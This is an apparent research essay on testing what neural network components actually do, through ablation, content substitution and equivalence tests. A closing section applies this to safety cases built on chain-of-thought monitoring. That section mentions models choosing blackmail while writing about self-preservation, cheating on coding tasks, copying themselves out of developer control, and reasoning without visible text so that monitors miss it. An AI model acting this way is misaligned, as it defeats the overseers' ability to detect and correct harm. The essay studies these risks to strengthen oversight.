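| Replaced with another input's broadcast: correct answers lost | 96 | 84 |
| Donor's message transplanted: new combined answers | 76 | 134 |
| Random change of the same size: new combined answers | 3 | 2 |

The transplant shows that the models still use the workspace's content, because replacing the broadcast with another input's did much more damage than zeroing it. Zeroing alone would make the workspace look nearly unnecessary. The direct link can act as a backup when the workspace is blank, and training had prepared these models for zeros but not for a wrong message. Zeroing was misleading in the opposite direction in Kshirsagar's chess model, where it made thoughts with little useful content look essential.

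The number of new combined answers doesn't measure the workspace's full contribution, because the direct link still carries information from the original input. Transplanting all three of the sender's usable workspace messages, instead of only the last, increased the number to 158 and 211. Transplanting the contents of the direct link produced 171 and 123.

Restoring the receiver's queries undid nearly all the effects of transplants through either route. The test can therefore show where the receiver uses information, but not which route delivered it. Researchers who find one channel in a large model and restore the queries of the part that reads it still have to intervene separately on other possible routes.

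### What carries over to pretrained models

He and Wu applied the content and mechanism tests to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained language model. The model first answers a question about ownership with a name. The user then provides a table of names and locker codes and asks for that person's code. To answer, the model has to combine the name, which is the message, with the table.

Transplanting the name's internal state from another conversation raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The transplant changed 72 outputs. For 70 of these, restoring the original attention weights brought back the old answer, and installing the new weights without the transplant reproduced the new answer. Random changes of the same size to the weights passed both tests in only 2 cases.

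This shows that researchers can apply the method to a pretrained transformer when they know where the message is. But it is a weak test of relaying against combining, because the table appears only after the model has written the name, and the model's state at a word can't depend on later text. The name's state therefore couldn't have contained a locker code to relay. A stricter experiment would put the table first, so that the model could find the code before writing the name.

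Ablation again gave incomplete evidence. Replacing the attention information stored at the name with an average reduced the number of correct answers from 100 to 69. The model could still find the person another way, by reading the earlier ownership facts.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) looks in several Claude models for a workspace that nobody designed. It uses a "Jacobian lens". For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the internal state that, on average across many contexts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. The report calls the space of states built from a few of these directions the J-space.

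Decoding a word from the J-space doesn't show that the model uses it. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the work, compares an unused J-space to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To test whether the model uses the J-space, the researchers swapped its contents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers replaced its internal "spider" direction with "ant", it answered "6". Such swaps produced the predicted answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions.

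Relaying could explain this result too, because the "spider" direction might already contain part of the answer "8". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that later layers still did some of the computation.

Making the same swap in different questions gives more direct evidence. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. No single finished answer fits all three questions, so later processing must have combined the country with the question. But across a wider set of concepts and questions, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may have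 used another route, or the lens may have found the wrong direction.

To test for other routes, the researchers built representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the remainder changed the answer to the predicted one in 28% of cases. This fell to 6% when they held the relevant J-space content at its original values. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the J-space, but the result doesn't rule out every other route.

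It is also less clear what counts as a sender or receiver in Claude. The model has no obviously separate input modules, and information passes from layer to layer instead of looping back to earlier processors. Dehaene and Naccache add that the J-space shares its units with other processing, whereas their theory predicts neurons specialised for the workspace. The experiments can show that later layers use a concept to produce an answer, but they can't show which part does which work as exactly as in AFGW, where He and Wu knew what each module could read.

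## Why tests of the same component disagree

When He and Wu gave their modules a second route, blanking the main channel did little harm, but filling it with the wrong content did much more harm. Both results are correct, because a test's result depends on how the rest of the network responds to the change, what replaces the original content, and which and how many inputs the researchers use.

### Backup behaviour

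In *The Hydra Effect*, researchers at Google DeepMind measured each layer's importance in two ways while a language model with 7 billion weights completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output raises the score of the model's top answer when nothing else changes. Its total effect is how far that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

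For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal can also disrupt later layers that depend on it. Later layers compensated for the loss. When the researchers ablated the attention in layer 18, for example, the attention in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late layers that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablation showed only about 30% of the layer's contribution.

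Suppose a two-part network has the output y = x + f, where x normally carries a signal u. If f is 0 when x works and u when x fails, the output is u either way. The direct effect of x is then u, but its total effect is zero. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, could lead a network to learn such a backup, but this model's training didn't use dropout.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model produce "Mary". The model's score for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than its score for "John", and removing all three heads changes this difference by only 0.28. Removing them along with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.

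A fully dormant backup can provably look identical to an irrelevant part in measurements of single parts of the intact network. One solution is to ablate each candidate with and without the main heads in place, and measure how much its effect grows when they are gone. This found the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most "backup" parts are active all along, rather than waiting for a failure. They gradually weakened and then reversed a key signal in four models that were judging whether statements were true, and tracked 81 units that could respond. Of these, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a unit that switched on after a failure would do nothing at first and then jump. Of the 68, 52 counteracted the signal. Removing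 the signal also removes this opposition, so the output partly recovers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect without removing anything. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, they report that layers in five of seven model families partly cancel the output of the layer just before them.

Compensation also varies between models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared models after removing enough attention heads to reduce direct support for the right name by 0.5. A model with 410 million weights compensated for the whole loss, while 0.38 of it remained in one with 12 billion. The same test could therefore make a part look unnecessary in a small model and important in a large one.

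### Redundancy that disappears under load

A network or system may have spare capacity that runs out when its task gets harder. *ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) is a memory system for AI agents that combines many mechanisms inspired by neuroscience. Bering switched off 15 of its components one at a time in a simulation with a moderate and a stress setting. The moderate setting had 300 facts, 45 simulated days and a decay rate of 0.15 per day. The stress setting had 500 facts, 60 days and a rate of 0.25. The table shows how five of the removals changed quality, which combines how much the memory retained with how precisely it retrieved facts.

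| Component removed | Moderate | Challenging | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of each memory | 0.0% | −54.2% | −93.7% |
| Review scheduling | 0.0% | −93.1% | −92.6% |
| Simulated sleep | −34.4% | −91.1% | −78.9% |
| Protection of established memories | 0.0% | 0.0% | −5.8% |
| Priority map | −0.1% | −0.1% | +2.0% |

At moderate load, 14 of the 15 removals appeared not to reduce quality. Under stress, nine removals reduced quality and one raised it. Five of those nine had no measured effect at moderate load but caused losses of more than 89% under stress. The remaining five of the 15 removals couldn't have shown an effect at any load. Four of those components multiplied every score by the same number, which can't change a ranking, and the fifth depended on a condition that never occurred in the simulation.

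The simulation used simplified versions of ZenBrain's components, so these numbers don't measure what the real ones contribute. Bering changed the decay rate, the number of days and the amount of data together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Each change went in the same direction in all ten runs, but the results don't meet the stricter statistical threshold needed for 15 comparisons. The experiment shows that an easy test can hide a large dependence on a component, but we can't infer from it how often this happens in working systems.

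### The choice of replacement value

Removing a component means replacing its output with another value, and the replacement can do damage of its own. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 when a statement is true and 3 when it is false. Setting it to 4 removes this information, but setting it to 0 also makes every statement look more false than any the network has seen. Ahmad and colleagues describe every replacement as a dose of this kind of shift. When the replacement is zero, an average or a value from a random input, the data, not the experimenter, determine the dose.

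Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), separate the two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information the network needs. Spoofing gives it false information, or a combination of signals that never occurred in training and that later layers may handle badly. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant

a* = argmin E[L(M(X; a), M(X))]

where M(X) is the network's normal output, M(X; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference. They start from the component's average output and adjust it by gradient descent. Zeros and averages are constants too, and values drawn from random inputs are a mixture of constants, so none of these can do less damage on average than the best constant.

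On the task with Mary and John, replacing a component's output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zeros, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its average, for the median component of GPT-2. So most of the damage from zeros came from spoofing. Spoofing is probably also why zeros ruined Kshirsagar's chess model when random vectors didn't.

Replacing a component's output with the best constant differs from removing the component, though. One of the video memories that Tiwari and colleagues tested kept its full benefit when it held only an average. Optimal ablation should therefore show almost no loss for that memory, although switching it off would lose the whole benefit. Optimal ablation measures how much the network needs information that varies from input to input, and misses any benefit that a constant can provide.

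For some purposes, values from a carefully chosen second input may be better than averages or optimal constants. They gave better results in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of finding the parts of a network responsible for a task. But *MIB* also used values of this kind to score the results, which favoured that method.

Copying only some of the values from one natural state into another can produce an unnatural state, even though every value is real. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. If all natural states lie within a distance of 1 of the centre, combining the horizontal position of (1, 0) with the vertical position of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate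 a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, which may even produce the answer the researchers predicted.

### Effects that an average hides

A component can be essential for a few inputs and irrelevant to the rest. If a network needs its retriever for only 2% of questions, removing it lowers overall accuracy by at most 2 points. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which compressing networks disproportionately harmed performance on rare examples.

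The choice of benchmark can also make tests of the same component disagree. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* tests models that combine attention with layers that keep a running summary of the text and need less computation. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, removing attention from the middle third of the network reduced the score on GSM8K's maths problems from 40% to zero. The score on a common-sense test fell from 51.2% to 41.2%, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, went from 22.3% to 22.5%. The maths result comes from only 50 problems, and the TruthfulQA score was already so low that it had little room to fall. Still, someone who ran only TruthfulQA could easily have concluded that this attention had little or no function.

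Researchers can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which inputs should need the component if it works as designed, and reporting the results on those inputs separately. For example, the object pointer in the video model SAM 2 seemed useless until Tiwari and colleagues looked at objects that had just reappeared. Counting how many individual answers changed also helps, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average.

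### Damage without a control

Removing almost any large part of a network will lower its accuracy, so a drop doesn't show that the part had a special role. The study of hybrid models controls for this by removing the same number of layers at random. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, six with ordinary attention and 18 with a form that takes less compute. Its average score on five benchmarks was 47.6%.

| Layers removed | Average score | Score with as many random layers removed |
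|---|---|---|
| All 18 cheaper layers | 20.2% | 19.9% |
| All 6 ordinary attention layers | 21.0% | 20.6% |

Either removal seems to do severe damage when considered alone, but removing random layers does as much. These scores are also close to chance, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, has more room to show differences, but the result depends on which random layers are removed for comparison. Removing the six attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625. Removing six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average over five trials, which makes attention seem much less important, but most of that average came from one trial that removed the network's first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four trials averaged about 350. The first layer isn't an attention layer, so a fairer control would have left it in place,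 and removing attention would then probably have raised perplexity more than removing random layers.

A random control can also show that a test is sensitive enough to detect damage. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) studies models trained on gene activity in single cells. Removing up to 50 of the attention heads that seemed most related to gene regulation did no significant harm, while removing random heads did. The harm from removing random heads makes the lack of significant harm from removing the selected heads more informative.

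### Failing to find an effect

Any component can look useless when it is tested on too few inputs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) recommends an equivalence test for claims that two models perform the same. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is equivalent to checking that the entire 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

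Suppose we decide that a loss or gain of less than 2 percentage points doesn't matter, then remove a component and compare the network's answers to the same questions. Here are the results for a small test and for one nine times as large:

| Questions | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Net loss | 90% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 14 | 10 | 1.0 point | −1.0 to 3.0 |
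| 3,600 | 126 | 90 | 1.0 point | 0.3 to 1.7 |

The small test neither detects a loss nor rules out a loss of 3 points, so it is inconclusive. The large test detects a loss and shows that it is smaller than 2 points. The component helps, but by less than the amount we had decided would matter.

Researchers can estimate in advance how large an effect a test is likely to miss. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the rule that a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. The small test has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it would often miss a true loss of less than 3.4 points. Tu's robot experiment was also too small, and could not rule out a sizeable benefit from the adapter.

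Researchers need to fix the equivalence margin before seeing the data, because the conclusion can depend on it. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ways of routing text to different parts of a language model. With a margin of 0.02 in the loss, five of ten pairs of models counted as equivalent, and with 0.03 all ten did. If no margin was chosen in advance, researchers can still report the largest effect consistent with the data and let readers judge whether it matters.

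### A practical order of tests

Before starting, choose the margin, the matched controls and the inputs on which the component should matter, including some difficult ones. Cheap tests can then come first:

1. Check that the component changes the output at all. Run the network with the component on and off, and use a large disturbance to confirm that the edit reaches the network. If switching the component off changes nothing, even on inputs that should need it, look for a backup by removing other parts along with it. If there is still no change, stop and call the component vestigial for this model and these inputs. The empty coding adapter on Hugging Face would fail at this step.

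2. Measure how much the trained network needs the component. Use several replacement values and compare the damage with a matched control. If the loss stays within the margin, someone who only wants a smaller model can stop here and remove the component for this kind of use. A clear loss that exceeds the control's and doesn't depend on one replacement value shows that the network needs the component. Neither result shows what the component does.

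3. Replace its content with content from another input, and with an average. If the benefit survives, stop and call the component repurposed, because it helps without the right information. If there was no benefit to begin with and the substitutions change almost no answers, the component is vestigial. If wrong content changes the answers but removal did little harm, the network uses the component and probably has a backup.

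4. Test the computation. Choose a donor for which the designed function and each rival explanation predict different answers. Answers that match the design justify saying that the component works as designed on this kind of input. Answers that match a rival, such as relaying a finished answer, mean that it is repurposed. If they match none of the predictions, the list of explanations is incomplete and there is no verdict yet.

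5. Train the network without the component, using the same data, computation and effort on tuning, and repeat the training several times. If the simpler network performs equally well within the margin, the component deserves no credit for the architecture's performance. The original network may still depend on it, as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model depends on its high-level state, so this result doesn't overturn the earlier verdicts. Someone who is only choosing an architecture for a new model can go straight to this step.

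## What misattributed function does to safety claims

Misjudging a component usually costs some computation or accuracy. It costs more when people rely on the component to keep a system safe. Developers can set out their reasons for relying on it in a safety case, which Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, defines as a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. When a safety claim depends on a component C with a function F, the argument has this form:

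1. If C performs F, people can notice or prevent a certain harm.
2. C performs F in this system.
3. People can therefore notice or prevent that harm in this system.

The second step is a factual claim about a trained network, so inferring it from the design is risky. Two networks with the same architecture can use a component differently, as He and Wu's did.

Here are four safety claims, with the senses of "use" that each one needs:

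| Safety claim | What has to be true of the component | Test that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's written reasoning reveals harmful intent | Presence, need and content: the intent is in the text, and the model can't do the harm without what it writes | Measure harmful abilities without the text, edit the text, and test whether a monitor detects known cases |
| Citations let a reader check an answer | Nothing, if the reader only wants support for the answer; content, if the answer is supposed to come from the passage | Put a false value in the passages and ask again |
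| Removing an adapter or module removes a trait | Need: the trait depends on the component and nothing else supplies it | Remove the component and test for the trait itself |
| Inspecting a memory or planning state shows what the system will do | Presence, content and mechanism: the plan is there, and the system acts on it in the way the inspector assumes | Swap in another state and check for the predicted action |

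None of these claims needs credit. A monitor can rely on a component even if another architecture would have worked as well without it.

### Written reasoning as evidence of intent

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why reading a model's reasoning could expose misbehaviour. Some tasks are too hard for the model unless it writes out intermediate steps. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to.

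Models' tendency to think out loud supports only a weak safety claim. If a model can do something harmful without writing about it, harmless-looking text is poor evidence that it doesn't intend harm. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring could then create a "false sense of safety". Alarming text can also mislead. Models wrote about preserving themselves, but those sentences had almost no effect on whether they chose blackmail.

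Schulz therefore builds the safety case on necessity. The case argues that the model can't cause the harm without its written reasoning, and that a monitor would catch any reasoning that made the harm possible. Ablation is weak evidence of what a component does, but it is the right test for the first claim, which is only about what the model can do without the text.

The ablation can still give a wrong answer. If the model is free to work through the problem in its reply, the test overstates what it can do without reasoning in words. This makes the safety case harder to establish but doesn't create false confidence. Understating the model's ability is more dangerous. Filler text helps some models, so a test that forces an immediate answer can miss some of what a model can do without meaningful text. The safety case needs the model's best score across all conditions without meaningful text,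 including those with filler.

This argument also has to be made separately for each harm. Schulz sketches it for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control, and points out that a harm the model could cause without any readable reasoning needs a different safety case. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks require extended reasoning, but they treat this as an open question.

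A model can depend on its written reasoning and still leave its intent out of it, so showing that dependence supports only part of the safety claim. The claim also requires evidence that monitors find the intent when it exists.

### Citations as a check on answers

Abbas and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced it. A correct citation is often enough. A nurse who wants to check a dose can open the cited guideline and compare the numbers, even if the model got its answer elsewhere.

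A citation can mislead people who assume that the model depends on the passage it cites. Suppose a hospital discovers an error in a guideline, replaces the document and expects the model to stop giving the old dose. If the old dose is stored in the model's weights, the model may keep giving it and cite the new guideline as its source. Models gave citations for claims from their weights about as often as for claims from their passages, so staff couldn't tell from the presence of a citation that the dose came from the weights. The hospital could test for this in advance by changing doses in a copy of the guidelines and checking whether the answers change too.

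Even a correct citation can reassure readers too much. Suppose four retrieved passages give one date for an event and a fifth gives another. A model that already has the fifth passage's date in its weights may cite only that passage, so the reader sees only a source that agrees with the answer. The passage is still a source for the date, so Abbas and colleagues go a little too far when they write that a passage that didn't produce the claim is evidence "lacking confirmatory power". But the model cited it because it matched the date in its weights, so the reader should rely less on that agreement and look at the other four passages.

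### Removal as a safeguard

Removing a component is most reliable when the rest of the model has never changed. In *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, Konduru (2026) distinguishes a model's original weights from a separate addition, such as a LoRA adapter. Deleting the addition restores the original model exactly if training changed nothing else. Once training has changed the original weights, there is no general way to recover the original behaviour without a saved copy of them or more training.

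Deleting an adapter is guaranteed to restore the original model, but not to remove the trait, because the original model may already have it. Experiments by Gröger and colleagues suggest that many adapters mostly switch on abilities the base model has from pretraining. Deleting such an adapter makes the model less likely to use the ability but doesn't remove it. A safety case that depends on the model lacking the ability would then fail, even though the adapter was completely removed.

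The guarantee also doesn't apply if other parts of the network learned while the component was attached. With inoculation adapters, for example, developers train a second adapter alongside the first, then discard the first. The remaining model differs from the original, so someone has to test it for the bad trait.

To measure how much of the original behaviour returns, Konduru defines a recoverability factor:

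RF = 1 − D(f₀ ‖ f_rec) / D(f₀ ‖ f_adapt)

Here f₀ is the original model, f_adapt is the adapted model and f_rec is the model after removal. D is the KL divergence between two models' output probabilities, averaged over test inputs. An RF of 1 means that removal fully restored the original behaviour on those inputs, and 0 means that it brought the model no closer to the original.

RF can be high even when the trait that matters remains. Suppose training changes a model's writing style on every input and makes it give dangerous advice on one input in a hundred. The change in style contributes 1.00 to the average divergence and the dangerous advice contributes 0.04. If the removal reverses only the style, RF is 1 − 0.04/1.04, or 0.96, although all the dangerous advice remains. A developer who wants to claim that a trait is gone should measure the trait directly, on inputs likely to produce it.

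Deleting only part of a component is even less certain to remove a trait. When Nadaf deleted the part of an adapter that seemed to encode a reckless persona, this didn't selectively reduce broad misalignment. In a network whose modules trained together, other modules may also take over the deleted part's function and preserve the trait.

### Inspecting a memory or a plan

An operator might display a system's planning state and approve an action if the plan looks acceptable. This works only if the state contains the plan and the system follows it. If the system acts on information held elsewhere, its actions can differ from the plan the operator approved.

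A component's name is a poor guide to where the plan is. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the solution seems to be in the high-level state on Sudoku but mainly in the low-level state on mazes. A monitor built for the Sudoku model would therefore read the wrong state in the maze model.

Readable content isn't enough either. Aswal and colleagues found the same readable patterns in their control models and concluded that continuous thoughts are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". In their patching experiments on arithmetic, copying a single thought into another problem's run restored little of the original output, while copying all the thoughts together restored much more in Coconut and CODI. Someone who tested each thought separately could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered much.

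In a better test, the experimenter reads the state, predicts what the system will do if that state is replaced with a particular alternative, and then makes the replacement. Anthropic's swap of "spider" for "ant" was a test of this kind. For a planning state, the prediction should be about the action the operator cares about. Tests of the robot controller Mem-0 on the block-exchange task showed that a change in movement alone isn't enough.

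### Two ways to be wrong

Developers who mistakenly believe that an idle component is active count it as a safeguard, and may put less effort into other safeguards. Monitoring an idle component can look successful for a long time, because the monitor raises no alarms and nothing goes wrong in ordinary use.

Believing that an active component is idle leads people to stop watching it or delete it. A developer who tested Coconut only on graph questions might stop inspecting its thoughts, or might delete them to save computation and then learn from users that the model needed them for arithmetic.

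This second mistake is easy to make when a component's effects are rare. Suppose a component affects the answer on one input in 200. A test on 100 random inputs has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of including none of the affected inputs. The component would then look idle, even if the inputs it affects are the ones where harm could occur.

Avoiding each of these mistakes requires a different standard of evidence. Developers need positive evidence that a component performs its function on the relevant inputs before they count it as a safeguard. Before they stop monitoring it or delete it, they need evidence that any effect it has on those inputs is too small to matter. Many components will meet neither standard, and the cautious choice is to keep monitoring them but leave them out of the safety argument. However, monitoring takes time and computation, and a harmful component may be worth removing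 before anyone fully understands it.

### How much confidence a test should add

A weak test can make a safety claim sound well supported without adding much to it. Suppose developers are 80% confident that a component works as designed. They remove it and performance falls. If this would happen 95% of the time with a component that works as designed and 70% of the time with one that doesn't, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

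(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.84

The 70% is high because a repurposed component, such as a channel that relays finished answers, often does real work.

Now suppose they use a content substitution instead, and the output changes as the design predicts. With probabilities of 90% for a component that works as designed and 10% for one that doesn't, their confidence rises to 97%. All of these probabilities are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on their exact values:

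| Test | Positive result if it works as designed | Positive result if it doesn't | Confidence after a positive result | Confidence after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 95% | 70% | 84% | 40% |
| Content substitution | 90% | 10% | 97% | 31% |

A positive ablation lowers the chance of being wrong from 20% to about 16%, while a positive substitution lowers it to about 3%. It would take about seven independent positive ablations to match one positive substitution. In practice, repeated ablations of the same component aren't independent, because if the network relies on a repurposed component, removing it will do damage every time.

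A negative ablation result is more informative than a positive one because it halves the developers' confidence, but this holds only if removing a working component nearly always does visible damage. If backups hide the damage so often that a working component also has a 70% chance of giving a negative result, the result is equally likely whether or not the component works, and confidence should stay at 80%. The developers therefore need a rough idea of how often backups occur before they can interpret a negative result.

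### Does a monitor need faithful reasoning?

This may ask too much of a monitor. Korbak and colleagues argue that written reasoning can be useful as an extra layer of safety even if it doesn't represent a model's whole reasoning process. Schulz argues more specifically that the safety case only has to show that the model can't reason its way to the dangerous act without the monitor detecting it. Irrelevant or invented steps elsewhere in the text don't weaken that argument.

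A model that fails a faithfulness test, for example by not mentioning the professor whose hint swayed its answer to an exam question, may still have to write out the steps of a long and dangerous task. The safety case depends on whether the model has to write out those steps, so a failed test proves only a limited amount about safety.

A further reply is that developers can judge a monitor by what it catches, without explaining how the model uses its text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes monitorability as a concrete alternative to faithfulness. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, and measures it with 13 evaluations of three kinds:

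- Some change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed.
- Others use problems with only a few possible methods of solution, and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
- The rest test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

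The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 90% of good ones scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no good ones. In almost every setting, monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than those with access to only actions and final outputs.

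This is strong evidence that the text is useful for oversight, and it is more direct than an ablation or a substitution. It also tests the monitor and the model together, so it can reveal when a monitor fails to understand informative text. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests that such measurements could help determine how much and what kind of monitoring an agent needs.

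The score alone isn't enough to make that decision. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 100,000 runs. The monitor with a score of 0.81 would catch nine of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. That is impractical if a person has to investigate each alarm, but it may be fine if the system can run the task again. Korbak and colleagues mention this use for monitors with many false positives.

### When the model or its training changes

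A detection record applies to the model, the monitor and the kinds of cases in the test. If a monitor catches all of 100 bad cases, its miss rate on similar cases could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level, and the result sets no such bound for different cases. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly says of its alignment evaluations that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also notes that better-aligned models may misbehave less often in evaluations, which leaves fewer cases on which to test a monitor.

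A record of monitorability can go out of date within a year. In December 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did not materially reduce monitorability, though it had examined only two training runs. In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally "easy to monitor". By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that monitorability had fallen relative to the previous model and called for ways to audit models beyond reading their written reasoning. In early December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in the institute's own tests.

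In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026) calls reasoning monitoring its "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training works, but writes that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". Pachocki gives three reasons: the reasoning increasingly mixes with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, models have more control over what they write, and they can do more without writing anything. The third directly weakens the premise that a model needs the text to do something dangerous.

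Research since then supports that explanation. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that base models reason better without written steps when they have lower perplexity or certain changes to their architecture. They call their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and proposes that all leading developers publish their models' perplexity. A model that can do more reasoning without text may still write everything down, but the safety case can no longer rely on the model needing to do so.

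Even when a monitor has a good record, knowing what a component does helps developers predict which changes could make the monitor stop working. If detection depends on the model needing to write out its reasoning, a better base model is a reason to test again, even if nobody has changed the monitor. A change in what training rewards is also a reason to test again if detection depends on the model's habit of writing openly.

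OpenAI had to do a check of the second kind after it accidentally graded models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. It tries to avoid this because it could teach models to write reasoning that merely looks good. OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. A record from before the change could not have provided this reassurance.

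Regular reporting helps outsiders notice when a claim no longer holds. In April 2026, OpenAI said it would include monitorability results in the system cards of its future leading models as long as monitorability remained an important part of its safety strategy. Korbak and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers evaluate and report monitorability. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice turns this proposal into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

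Developers may also be able to train the function they need. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This training improved monitorability in three kinds of model whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. In models without such damage, it made unsafe responses easier to predict and increased the effect of the reasoning on the final answer. The last result is important because a model could earn the reward without it, by deciding first and then writing an accurate account of its decision. A developer who uses this method would still have to repeat both the detection tests and the tests of whether the answer depends on the reasoning.
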